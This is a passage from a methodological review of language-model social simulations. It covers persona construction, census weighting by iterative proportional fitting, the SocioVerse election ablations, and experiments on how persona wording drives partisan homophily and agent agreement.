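The personas made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but they raised it for some groups and lowered it for others. With Llama-2-13B, the persona raised accuracy by 1.9 points for people on low incomes and lowered it by 1.2 for people on medium incomes. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points for the 45 people with the least education and fell by 0.9 for the 1,148 with the most. The largest changes tended to be in small groups, where chance also has the most influence. A researcher comparing such groups in a simulation could mistake these shifts for differences between people.

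Both models are small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023. Recent systems are better at predicting which way a group leans. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes a system that predicts group answers without interviewing anyone. In results published in 2026, it scored 84.3% on predicting the direction of group differences, compared with 82.9% for Claude Opus 5, 80.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.8% for a statistical model using demographics. A prediction of no difference counted as half right, so a model that ignored the groups would have scored 50%.

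Knowing the direction of group differences only modestly improved the predicted percentages. On questions held out of training, the system's predictions were off by an average of 4.5 points, meaning that 4.5% of answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Using the national figure for every group gave an error of 5.6 points. Knowing the group removed about a fifth of the error, which is roughly what one would expect if most disagreement occurs within groups.

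Other recent tests have been less favourable. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slow way of generating silicon samples with GPT-5.4, in a country that this research has rarely covered. The quick way was at least as good, but both differed meaningfully from the human sample. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff put questions from outside researchers to 2,000 American adults and to a matching synthetic sample. The synthetic sample failed to reproduce the human answers on both political and non-political topics. Verasight, the polling firm that published the report, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result.

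### Personas that a model writes

A bare list of demographics makes a dull character, so designers often have a language model add details such as hobbies, values and a life story. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what the additions do. They generated about a million personas with six open models, in four versions with increasing amounts of model-written content:

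1. The plainest personas had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from the census with their real joint distribution.
2. The next version added facts such as income, education and occupation, which a model chose from fixed categories.
3. A further version added subjective traits such as political views and lifestyle.
4. The richest version was a free biography that a model wrote from the census facts.

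Language models then simulated these people's votes in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. The plain census personas came closest to the real results, and each addition to them moved the simulated electorate further left. In one 2024 run, where Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the biographies and simulated the votes, the Democratic candidate won every state. In the real election, Donald Trump won 31 of the 50. The shift appeared across the six models, and telling the model to stay neutral made no substantial difference.

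A likely explanation is the tone of the biographies, which became more positive as the models wrote more. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, and hardship was largely missing. Li and colleagues also found that agents with richer personas were more likely to prefer an expensive eco-friendly car to a cheaper one and *La La Land* to *Transformers*, but they had no human answers to those questions for comparison.

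An attribute inferred from someone's posts may be wrong, but it rests on some evidence about that person. A detail that a model invents from demographics adds no information beyond the demographics themselves, only the model's assumptions about people with that demographic profile. Such details include the attributes that SOCIOVERSE2 generates to fill gaps and the voting habits in Shirani and Bayati's Facebook simulation.

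Having a model write the profiles isn't the problem in itself. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) also uses model-written profiles, but it bases them on each respondent's own earlier answers, and some versions add the most relevant of those answers to the prompt. These summaries can leave things out, but they still describe a particular person.

### Agents built from interviews

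If demographics contain too little information, researchers can ask people more. Park, Zou and colleagues did this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, using questions from an existing study of American lives and asking follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants also completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a standard survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated the tests two weeks later, which showed how consistent their responses were.

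In the first version of the study, interview agents scored about 85% on the GSS and agents given only demographics scored about 70%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that these figures are normalised, so 85% means 85% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. The November 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports raw accuracy on 150 questions. The last column below shows this accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency.

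| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph that the person wrote | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Agents given demographics scored about one point higher than a program that gives everyone the most common answer. So even a normalised score in the seventies can come from a simulation that barely distinguishes between people. In a check on 200 participants, the demographic agents matched an agent with no information about the person on 75% of answers, but matched the person on only 61%.

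Park and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. The trained model reached 62.2% when given only demographics and 75.2% when given interviews and survey answers. Training should have taught the model any link between demographics and answers that it had missed, so the low score suggests that demographic labels contain little information about most GSS questions, which better prompts would not fix.

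Richer information also restored some of the missing variety.

| | People | Demographic agents | Interview and survey agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of answers, relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

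Two of these distortions could seriously affect a simulated network. With a correlation of 0.57, ideology explains roughly a third of the variance in a typical simulated attitude, compared with about 7% among people. If a designer links agents of similar ideology, neighbours will agree far more than real friends do.

The last row is relevant to persuasion because it measures how strongly agents react to what they read in an experiment. Effect sizes are in units of standard deviation, so a narrower spread inflates them. If the spread in the experiments was 0.70 of the human one, as it was on the GSS, that would inflate them only about 1.4 times, and the rest would be overreaction. The median of 8.2 is a rough figure because it comes from only five experiments, but it suggests that simulated opinions may move too easily.

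Compression also varies by model. GPT-4o, an older model, showed little of it with demographic personas, so newer models do not necessarily give more varied answers.

Interviews did not help the agents match people's behaviour in the economic games. No prompted agent came closer to people's choices than the average choice of the whole sample did, and the agents were too rational whether they had demographics or a full interview. Posting and sharing are also behaviours, so the GSS scores probably overstate how well such agents would imitate someone on a social network.

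The evidence on fairness is mixed. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI described the interview agents in the first version as less biased, and Park said interviews kept models from "making race-based generalizations as often". But in the revision, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups was 1.8 points wider for interview agents than for demographic agents. Combining interviews with survey answers narrowed the gap between ideological groups from 7.9 points to 5.2, which equals the gap in people's own consistency.

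### What richer data can replace

Participants received $60 each for the two-hour interview and the first round of tests, so 1,000 agents would cost $60,000 in payments alone. Much less interview material might be enough. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and agents given bullet-point summaries scored 68.7%.

A fifth of an average transcript is about 1,300 words, not vastly more than the 30 posts that SocioVerse has for each X user. But interviewees talk about family, work, money and politics because they are asked to, while X users choose their own topics. Park's transcripts contained the answer to about one GSS question in ten and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten. Many users' posts would probably contain much less.

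*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) comes closer to the social media case. A model infers each persona from behavioural data and attaches demographic labels with confidence scores. The persona's description shapes the agent's answers, and the labels determine which group the agent counts toward. Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer instead of choosing one, so a single persona can reflect some of the disagreement within its group. The test compares groups defined by one attribute, such as people aged 30 to 49, and doesn't check combinations of attributes.

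None of this shows that an agent with a rich profile can do without demographics. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares demographic agents with agents built from about 175 survey answers each, but it gives both kinds the same seven demographic facts. Park's interview agents received only the transcript, but people telling their life story usually reveal their age, gender and education. These comparisons also don't test the effect of removing the label from an agent in a running network.

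Park and colleagues also used demographics to choose whom to simulate, recruiting participants with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party.

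## Weighting agents to match census totals

Park and colleagues could fill quotas because they recruited their participants. A simulator built on social media posts has to start with people who joined a platform and posted. To make these users represent a country, the researcher chooses target totals, such as the share of adults in each age group, and gives more weight to users from underrepresented groups.

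With one attribute, each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. If over-60s make up 25% of the country's adults but 5% of the pool, each of them counts five times. This weighting makes the estimate noisier. In a pool of 1,000, 50 people now account for a quarter of the estimate, which is about as precise as one from 543 equally weighted users.

Weighting on several attributes at once is harder, because correcting the age mix also changes the education mix. A census table of every combination would solve the problem, but many of the combinations simulators need don't appear in any census. The US census, for example, doesn't record party affiliation. Iterative proportional fitting (IPF), which pollsters call raking, needs only the separate totals for each attribute. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published the method in 1940.

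### Fitting a table by hand

Suppose a pool of 1,000 users contains 600 people under 40 and 500 graduates, but the target is 400 under 40 and 300 graduates. The first step corrects age by multiplying the weight of everyone under 40 by 400/600 and the weight of everyone older by 600/400. The second step multiplies the weights of graduates and non-graduates by the factors that correct education. This shifts the age totals slightly, so both steps are repeated, and the errors shrink with every round.

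| | Pool | Fit age | Fit education | Fit age again | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 400 | 267 | 192 | 218 | 208 |
| Under 40, no degree | 200 | 133 | 160 | 182 | 192 |
| 40 or over, degree | 100 | 150 | 108 | 100 | 92 |
| 40 or over, no degree | 300 | 450 | 540 | 500 | 508 |
| *All under 40 (target 400)* | 600 | 400 | 352 | 400 | 400 |
| *All with a degree (target 300)* | 500 | 417 | 300 | 318 | 300 |

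A young graduate ends up with a weight of 0.52 (208/400), and an older user without a degree with a weight of 1.69.

IPF keeps the pool's association between age and education. In the pool, the odds of having a degree are 2 to 1 for younger users and 1 to 3 for older ones, an odds ratio of 6. The ratio is still 6 in the final table because each step multiplies a whole row or column by one number, which cancels out of the ratio.

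IPF preserves the pool's association between age and education, which helps only if the country has a similar association. A platform that attracts young graduates will exaggerate the link between youth and education. If the country's odds ratio is 2, it has 155 young graduates per 1,000 adults, but IPF gives 208. Drawing age and education independently would give 120, which is closer. All three tables have the same totals, so comparing them with the published marginals can't show which is right.

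IPF also can't add kinds of people who are missing from the pool. If the pool has no older graduates, that cell stays at zero whatever the multiplier. In this example, IPF can still match both targets by making every graduate young. If instead the pool has no older people without degrees, all 600 older people would have to be graduates, but the target is only 300 graduates. The procedure then alternates between matching one target and matching the other, without converging.

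### People who never joined

Even a cell with many people in it can be unrepresentative, because those people chose to use the platform. Suppose a fifth of women over 60 use it, and 70% of those users follow politics closely, compared with 30% of non-users. Then 38% of all women over 60 follow politics closely. Weighting the users up to their census share gives the right number of older women, but 70% of them still follow politics closely. The correction assumes that users and non-users with the same demographics are alike, which can't be tested with census totals.

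Earlier corrections for who uses social media, such as the county weighting by Giorgi and colleagues, also had trouble with groups that had few members in the sample. Pollsters often handle such groups with multilevel regression and post-stratification, which estimates each group's opinion partly from similar groups and then weights the estimates by each group's share of the census population. A language-model simulator could do the same with its agents' answers, but the estimates would still depend on older users resembling older non-users.

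Weighting on inferred attributes adds another problem because it matches the inferred labels, rather than people's actual attributes, to the census totals. In the earlier example of a platform with 30% women, weighting the agents so that half were labeled women raised the actual share of women only to 33%.

### SocioVerse's election

For the election simulation in SocioVerse, Zhang and colleagues created 331,836 agents from users of X, about one for every thousand Americans. They took target totals from the Census Bureau's 2022 data on voting and registration and from the 2020 ANES. They ran IPF for each state on five attributes: gender, race, age group, ideology and party. Most runs did not converge, but 888 of the 918 fitted totals were within 5% of their targets.

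There are 18 targets for each state and the District of Columbia, or 918 in total. If gender has two categories, the five attributes can form up to 512 combinations. IPF always converges when the starting table has no empty cells and the totals agree, so its failure to do so in most states suggests that many combinations were empty or that the targets didn't add up to the same number of people.

A 5% gap could be large for an election. If it means five percentage points, a simulated state could have five points too many Democrats and five too few Republicans. If 95% of each party's members vote for their own candidate, that would shift the simulated vote by about 4.5 points, which is at least as large as the typical error Zhang and colleagues reported for battleground states.

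The simulation predicted the right winner in 92% of states when it used the language model Qwen2.5-72b, and its typical error in vote share was 0.037, or 3.7 points. In an ablation on the battleground states, Zhang and colleagues first removed the users' posts from the prompts, then also replaced the fitted mix of people with what they call a random demographics distribution. The table gives the error in vote share, with the share of states called correctly in brackets.

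| | Full system | No posts | No posts, random demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70b | 0.045 (73%) | 0.051 (53%) | 0.386 (60%) |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 0.031 (80%) | 0.033 (80%) | 0.370 (60%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.039 (80%) | 0.052 (80%) | 0.323 (67%) |

Removing the posts made little difference to the vote share, while also randomising the demographic mix made the error about six to eleven times larger. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both the posts and the demographic distribution matter. No run randomised the mix alone, so the ablation can't show how much a random mix adds to the error when the agents still have their users' posts, which often reveal a person's politics.

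Battleground states split nearly evenly, so an error of 0.37 in the last column means that a typical simulated state voted about 87 to 13 for one side. An even draw from the parties should have produced something closer to a tie. Either the random mix was very lopsided or many agents voted against their party label. The simulation still called 60% of the states correctly, since predicting that one candidate wins every state is correct for the states that candidate really won. With Llama3-70b, the random mix called more states correctly than the fitted mix without posts.

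Two of the five weighted attributes, party and ideology, are political, so the ablation doesn't prove that demographics make the simulation accurate. A wrong mix shifts the vote by roughly the share of people who change category times the voting gap between the categories. If women are 10 points more Democratic than men, replacing every man in a state with a woman moves the vote by 5 points. With a racial gap of 53 points, like the one in party registration in North Carolina, 70% of the electorate would have to change race to produce an error of 0.37. With a gap of about 90 points between parties, 41% would have to change party. So party and ideology probably account for most of the effect of weighting.

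Running the simulation once weighted only on age, gender and race, and once weighted only on party, would test this. A useful baseline would use no language model and multiply each party's share in a state by the fraction of its members who usually vote for its candidate. Guessing 50% in every battleground state would probably also come close to the full system's error of 3 to 5 points, so the low error is not strong evidence that the agents behave like voters.

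### The tests on news and spending

SocioVerse's second test simulated how Rednote users reacted to the release of ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues treated the users in their pool who were interested in technology as the potential audience, and drew 20,000 agents with the same joint distribution of gender, age, education and consumption level. They call this identical distribution sampling. It needs no IPF, because the pool already contains every combination of these traits. They compared the agents' answers to 18 questions with the "real" answers of users who had posted about ChatGPT.

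Those users never answered the questions. Zhang and colleagues turned them into agents too, and had the same language model answer for both groups. Any bias the model applies to everyone therefore cancels out in the comparison. If it makes every agent one point too enthusiastic on a five-point scale, both sets of answers rise by a point and match just as well. The researchers gave the agents only posts from before the release, but the GPT-4o version they used dates from August 2024, long after it. The test shows that, for a given model, agents chosen by four inferred labels give similar answers to agents chosen by what they posted about, but not that either group answers as people did.

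The third test does use outside data. Zhang and colleagues gave 16,000 agents a questionnaire on monthly spending and compared the results with China's official household statistics for 31 regions. They sampled Rednote users in proportion to each region's population, but generated the agents' incomes from a formula based on regional averages, with a long tail for the richest 10%. Normalised errors were small, between 0.026 and 0.051 depending on the model. They were largest for housing.

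In this test, an agent's income does not have to match that of the user it is based on, so an agent based on a student might receive an executive's salary. The low error is better evidence that language models can roughly predict how Chinese households divide a given income than that Rednote users represent China.

### Borrowing and inventing the missing people

Zhang and colleagues tackled the gaps in the pool more openly in SOCIOVERSE2. Its population service has five pools:

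| Pool | Searchable records | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| X | 973,928 | Real users with inferred labels |
| Rednote | 9,158,404 | Real users with inferred labels |
| Nemotron-Personas USA | 59,994 | Synthetic people matched to American census totals |
| MatrAIx Persona 1M | 56,583 | Personas matched on one attribute at a time |
| PersonaHub | 199,466 | Synthetic descriptions without demographic fields |

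A researcher specifies the target totals and the attributes needed. The service picks the pool that covers most of these attributes as its anchor and fills in missing ones from similar records elsewhere. It then runs iterative proportional fitting (IPF), starting from the combinations of attributes in the anchor pool. PersonaHub can supply text but is not used in the weighting. MatrAIx states that its collection represents no real population.

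Filling in an attribute from similar records preserves its relationships with a person's other characteristics only as far as the attributes used for matching explain them. Suppose the service matches on age and gender to add religion. A 45-year-old woman who posts about her church every Sunday could then receive "no religion" from another 45-year-old woman. Across the population, religion would have the right relationship with age and gender, but hardly any with what people write.

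If the targets call for a combination that no pool contains, the researcher can either leave it out and report the gap or accept synthetic respondents, which the service labels as such. Synthetic respondents make every total match, but they fill the scarcest groups with agents about whom there is no evidence. Li and colleagues also found that agents move further left as a model adds detail to them, so if older rural conservatives are missing from X, invented ones may be a poor replacement.

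One study in SOCIOVERSE2 gives better evidence for weighting. It predicts American consumer confidence from 5,000 households in a government survey, so their ages, incomes and jobs are observed rather than inferred. GPT-4o answers the confidence questions for each household, and a post-stratification step spreads the answers over 250,000 simulated households in the right proportions. The average error was 1.36 index points with this step and 2.03 without it. Removing the personas raised the error to 3.48.

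Some of that accuracy comes from the previous month's official figure, which the forecast also includes. Removing the post-stratification step removes both the weighting and the enlargement to 250,000 households, so their effects can't be separated. The households also answer individually, whereas a social network simulation has to reproduce their influence on one another.

### Profiles made from published totals

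Some researchers draw each agent's profile from published percentages instead of using a pool. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* did this for its 15,000 agents. It describes them as matching American users of X, but its sources for age and gender cover users worldwide, and only its education source is specific to the United States.

The paper lists the shares for each attribute separately: 2% of agents are aged 13 to 17, 32.1% are 18 to 24, and 15% have a doctorate. If the researchers drew education independently of age, about 45 agents aged 13 to 17 and about 720 aged 18 to 24 have doctorates. The printed examples include a 19-year-old with a bachelor's degree, which suggests that the researchers did draw the two independently.

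The agents with impossible demographic profiles probably did little harm in this study, because the smallest effect of any intervention on how often agents engaged with news was more than ten times the largest difference between education groups. But such profiles would be useless for studying how young people with little education react to news, because the profiles would wrongly give degrees to half of the people in that group.

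A researcher can keep IPF from creating impossible people, such as teenagers with doctorates, by setting their count to zero in the starting table. IPF leaves zeros unchanged, which is also why it can't add real people who are missing from the table. Starting from survey microdata (records of individual respondents) sets these zeros automatically and keeps the real associations between traits.

### Matching answers instead of demographics

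Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, matched personas to personality data instead of demographic totals. They built over 160,000 personas from blogs, Reddit and Twitter, and had a language model answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each one. They then chose personas whose answers, taken together, resembled those of a million people who had completed the same questionnaire online.

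The selection has two stages. The first, importance-based selection, compares how common a persona's answers are among people with how common they are among the personas. If a pattern of anxious, withdrawn answers appears in 10% of people but only 5% of personas, personas with that pattern get a ratio of 2. The researchers keep the 70% of personas with the highest ratios. The second stage uses optimal transport to pair the remaining personas with human respondents so that the total distance between their answers is as small as possible. Personas whose answers are far from those of their matched respondents are less likely to make the final sample of 5,000.

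Hu and colleagues measured the gap between the simulated and human distributions of personality scores, where 0 would be a perfect match. With Qwen2.5-72B, the results were:

| How they chose the 5,000 personas | Distance from human scores |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.222 |
| IPF, as in SocioVerse | 0.206 |
| Identical distribution sampling, as in SocioVerse | 0.199 |
| Importance-based selection only | 0.183 |
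| Importance-based selection and optimal transport | 0.162 |

The comparison favours their method because it selects personas using the same questionnaire on which it is scored. If IPF matched demographic totals here, as it does in SocioVerse, its small gain would mean that matching the population's ages and genders does little to match its personalities.

On three other questionnaires, covering traits such as perseverance, the two-stage selection reduced the average distance by only 5% compared with random choice. Most of the advantage over existing persona collections came from the new pool itself, whose personas are based on what real people wrote. The average distance was 0.337 for the best public collection, 0.239 for a random sample from the new pool, and 0.226 for the selected sample.

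Selecting on the model's answers also mixes up errors in the makeup of the population with errors in how the model plays each persona. If the model plays shy people as too outgoing, the method will pick extra shy personas until the overall scores look right, leaving too many shy people in the population. A different model would need a different set of personas. The gain over random choice was 27% with Qwen2.5-72B, 25% with Llama-3-70B and 5% with Phi-4.

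The million human respondents were also volunteers who took an online test in English. Before any selection, Hu and colleagues discarded users with fewer than six posts, along with content that a model judged harmful. They acknowledge that this filtering can underrepresent adversity and social tension. That is a serious limitation for simulations of online conflict.

### Weights don't work after a conversation

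Survey researchers usually apply weights after people have answered. In a simulated network that is too late, because the agents have already influenced one another. Suppose 70% of the users in a pool are under 40, and 60% of them support a policy, compared with 30% of the older users. The target population is half under 40, so its support is 45%. If the agents all talk to each other and follow DeGroot's averaging rule, everyone ends up at the pool's average of 51%. Weighting the two age groups equally then changes nothing, since both are at 51%.

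The agents' demographic mix must match census totals before the simulation starts, so researchers draw some users several times and leave others out. They then have to place each copy in the network. They can connect it to the original user's friends, who will then hear from the same person twice, or they can invent new ties.

Shirani and Bayati took their census profiles and their Twitter network from unrelated sources, so they assigned profiles to network positions at random. This keeps the real combinations of age, education and occupation and the real distribution of followers, but it breaks any connection between the two. They warn that a very sociable person may be assigned a position with few ties.

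Random matching also removes homophily. If half the profiles are women, about half of all ties will join people of the same gender, however divided by gender the real network is. Tightly connected groups of Twitter users, who may have shared a town or a profession, are given a random mix of American profiles.

Shirani and Bayati's fix was to let the agents choose whom to follow. For each agent, GPT-4.1-Nano received the agent's profile, the people the agent followed and a random sample of others, and could follow or unfollow anyone based on a short public profile. The resulting homophily reflects the model's predictions of who befriends whom, and it will affect how far a message from a friend can spread.

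Systems such as S³ avoid this problem by keeping real users in their network positions and guessing their demographics. With two groups of equal size, labels that are 97% accurate preserve 88% of the network's real homophily, and labels that are 71% accurate preserve 18%. Randomly matching census profiles to positions preserves none, even though every profile is correct. A good guess about the person in a position can therefore be more useful for studying how attitudes spread between groups than an accurate census record of someone else.

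## Experiments that change what agents are told about themselves

Matching agents to a census, or profiles to positions in a network, determines who takes part in a simulation, but the agents' behavior depends partly on how their personas are worded. To measure this effect, researchers run the same platform several times and change only the personas. Differences between versions must then come from the personas or from chance, and repeating each version shows how much chance contributes.

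### Removing party statements from a persona

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos used this design in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, building each persona by turning a 2020 ANES respondent's answers into short sentences. One persona describes a married 32-year-old white woman from California who works as a data analyst and likes wine tasting. It includes political sentences such as "You are a strong Democrat" and "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020", and it lists people and groups she loves and hates. These lists come from the survey's feeling thermometers, where a rating of 90 or more became "love" and 10 or less became "hate".

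Each agent has two texts. The internal persona goes into every prompt for that agent, and other agents never see it. The model also writes a public biography of up to 140 characters, which other agents see when they decide whether to follow the author of a post.

The platform resembles Twitter and has 500 agents. At each of 5,000 steps, an agent reads ten posts and then reposts one, shares a news headline with a comment, or does nothing. If it reposts, it can also follow the author. Half the posts come from accounts the agent follows, and an algorithm that favours the opposing party picks the rest, so agents have many chances to follow opponents. The researchers ran each version ten times with GPT-4o mini.

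The researchers removed the partisan sentences in three cumulative stages: the love and hate lists, then the party identity, then the 2020 vote. Every version kept the demographics, interests, ideology (such as "slightly liberal") and the issues that the respondent considered most important. Before the simulation, the agents also answered a questionnaire about the two parties. It measured the thermometer gap, which is how many more points out of 100 they gave their own party than the other one.

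| Sentences removed | Thermometer gap | Judgements of character | Ties between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points above the real respondents' gap | Nearly all good traits go to the agent's own party and bad ones to the other | Almost none |
| Love and hate lists | Matches the survey | Unchanged | Almost none |
| Also party identity | Below the survey | Less one-sided | Close to real Twitter rates for Republican agents |
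| Also past vote | Below the survey | Less one-sided | Close to real Twitter rates for Democratic agents |

No version of the personas matched every benchmark. Removing only the love and hate lists produced the right thermometer gap, but left almost no ties between parties. Adjusting the personas to get the ties right made the agents' feelings about the parties milder than those of the people they represent.

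In the ablation, removing the love and hate lists, which come from thermometer ratings, changed the agents' thermometer ratings but not whom they followed. The sentence about party identity had the largest effect on ties. The E-I index measures segregation as the number of ties between parties minus the number within them, divided by the total. A score of −1 means that no ties cross party lines. The index was close to −1 with full personas and rose in the ablation, with the largest significant change after the researchers removed both the lists and the party identity.

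Removing the same sentences from only the public biographies had little effect. The segregation therefore came mainly from the instructions each agent followed when choosing, and much less from what its biography revealed to others. The biographies may also have mattered little because the agents still wrote their posts as partisan personas, which could reveal their politics.

The real Twitter rates are an imperfect target. Among users who also followed politicians during the 2012 election, 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. Among American state legislators, 21.5% of ties crossed party lines, an E-I score of −0.57. Ordinary users are probably less partisan than either group, so their networks may be more mixed.

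A version can also match a benchmark for the wrong reason. With all three layers removed, 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents were willing to follow someone from the other party. The 2012 data show a difference in the same direction. But a field experiment on Twitter, which the researchers cite, found that both sides prefer their own party about equally when forming ties. The difference in the 2012 data might therefore reflect whom people had the opportunity to follow, whereas the simulated difference comes from the agents' answers.

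The pattern held with a chronological feed and with three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini in a smaller simulation. A preliminary report on the experiment, *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026), found that agents formed tighter clusters as partisan sentences were removed, but the fuller study found no significant change in clustering.

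### Why one sentence might count for so much

The researchers attribute this to salience, meaning how prominent a topic is in someone's mind. Survey respondents answer questions about the parties even if they rarely think about them, and the survey records where they stand but often not how much they care. Each answer then becomes an instruction in every prompt, so a respondent who mentions politics twice a year becomes an agent that is prompted with its party at every decision. Even adding "You never talk about politics" could backfire, because naming a topic can make a model more likely to bring it up.

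The researchers added "You love soccer" to half the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half to test whether other interests would weaken the effect of the partisan sentences. Political polarisation stayed the same in every version. Polarisation between soccer lovers and haters grew unevenly as the researchers removed political sentences, but never reached the level of political polarisation.

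This fits the salience explanation, since removing some sentences seems to give the others more weight. But it also fits a simpler explanation, in which the model has learned from its training text that Americans sort themselves by party and seldom by sport. The platform may also have given agents few chances to act on a feeling about soccer, because its feed was sorted by party. A direct test, which the experiment did not include, would keep the party sentence and vary how much the persona cares about it, for example by adding that politics matters little to this person.

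The experiment also doesn't show what effect demographics have, because every persona kept age, race, religion and other demographic details. Every persona also kept ideology, so even the most reduced ones contained a strong political clue. The researchers suggest that personas built from interviews might reduce the problem, since interviewees talk at length about what matters to them. This is plausible, but they did not test it in a network. Park and colleagues' agents with interview and survey data still showed a stronger link between ideology and other attitudes than real people did.

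### Which attributes decide who connects

*LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024) examines which demographic attribute matters most when a language model chooses friends. Models built friendship networks among 50 personas, each with a gender, age, race, religion and party drawn to resemble the American population. In the two methods that gave the most realistic networks, the model picked friends from a list for one persona at a time. One of these methods also showed the model the friendships formed so far.

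Politics had the strongest influence on ties in both setups. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, cross-party ties were 82% rarer than chance when the model saw only the demographics, and 66% rarer when it also saw existing friendships. In the 2012 Twitter data they were 47% rarer. If the two parties were the same size, about 9%, 17% and 26% of ties, respectively, would cross party lines. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced no cross-party ties, and their networks split in two.

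Party is correlated with race and religion, so Chang and colleagues checked whether the model was sorting by another attribute instead. When they shuffled the attributes among the personas to break these correlations, political homophily was still by far the strongest. It was also the strongest when the personas contained only one attribute at a time, and when they paired party with one other attribute. When the model gave reasons, 86.7% of them mentioned politics, 43.0% religion, 21.8% age, 12.1% race and 7.3% gender. Models do not always report their reasons accurately, but the shuffling results also suggest that politics mattered most.

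Adding interests did not help, because the model generated them from the personas' demographics. It listed "social justice" as an interest for 62.5% of Democratic personas and 0.2% of Republican ones. Even when the prompts listed only interests, the networks divided mainly by party. The model seems to have the opposite fault with race and religion, producing less homophily than real networks have. Accurate race labels alone would therefore not give a simulated network realistic racial divisions.

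Homophily on each attribute also grew when the personas contained fewer attributes. A model given only a guessed gender and age will probably rely on them more than one given a full profile, so errors in a short persona matter more.

In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in 192 networks, varying the prompting method, language, cultural setting and model size. Politics was the strongest influence under three of the four prompting methods. Under the fourth, in which the model wrote the whole network from a single prompt, age was usually the strongest. Prompting in Hindi sharply changed homophily by religion but hardly affected homophily by party. The smaller differences are uncertain because there were only two runs per condition and every network used the same 50 personas.

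The choice of model also affected the networks. Those from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini differed on 9% to 10% of all possible ties, while those from GPT-4.1 nano differed from the others on 19% to 24%. Shirani and Bayati used GPT-4.1 nano to choose whom agents followed in their Facebook simulation, so a larger model given the same profiles might have built a noticeably different network.

### Whether agents act on the views they state

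A network also depends on what happens once two agents talk. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents' conversations fit the opinions they had given beforehand. They gave agents an age, gender, region, type of area and education, and sometimes told them to take a side. They asked each agent separately to rate its view on a topic from 1 to 5, and asked how willing it was to change its mind. They then paired agents for a conversation, and another language model scored their agreement at the end from 1 to 5. The nine topics ranged from taxes to Coca-Cola versus Pepsi.

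The broad pattern looked human. With Gemma 3 12B, agents with identical views reached an average agreement of 3.76, and agents with opposite views reached 1.90. Closer checks went badly:

- Telling both agents to take a firm stance should make opponents agree less. It raised their agreement by 0.20 points.
- Among pairs with opposite views, the least open-minded agents agreed the most.
- Two agents who both strongly liked something scored 4.8, while two who both strongly disliked it scored 2.6.

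Five of nine open models with up to 12 billion parameters passed the test of whether similar agents agree more, and seven passed the test of whether open-minded agents agree more. At most one model passed each of the four stricter tests.

No human pairs had the same conversations, so the agents were compared with theories of human persuasion, and real people might fail some of the tests too. The scoring could explain part of the gap between shared likes and shared dislikes. If the judging model mistook negative remarks about a topic for disagreement between the speakers, two agents who both hated taxes would score too low. The effect of the stance instruction is harder to explain this way.

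These agents were too agreeable, while the agents in the ANES experiment refused almost all contact with opponents. A simulated platform could have both errors, with too few ties between camps and too much agreement across the ties that exist. Agents choose whom to follow by comparing descriptions, which makes party labels decisive, whereas conversation brings out a model's tendency to be accommodating. The two experiments used different models, so nobody has yet seen both errors in one system.

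### The mix of personalities

Demographics are hard to vary in isolation, because changing a population's ages or races changes many other things the model assumes. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) instead varied personality, using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In 991 simulations, mostly with 100 agents over 30 rounds, the agents discussed contested topics on a platform with a feed and a changing follower network. Every five rounds they privately rated their opinions on a scale from −3 to +3.

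One experiment kept the average of every trait at the midpoint and changed only how much the agents differed from one another. Another condition used published trait averages and spreads from 320,128 people who took an online personality test. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B.

| Personality mix | Variance of opinion | Replies between agents on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| Very varied | 1.58 | 18% |
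| Baseline | 1.26 | 17% |
| Nearly alike | 0.49 | 4% |
| Published human averages and spreads | 0.48 | 3% |

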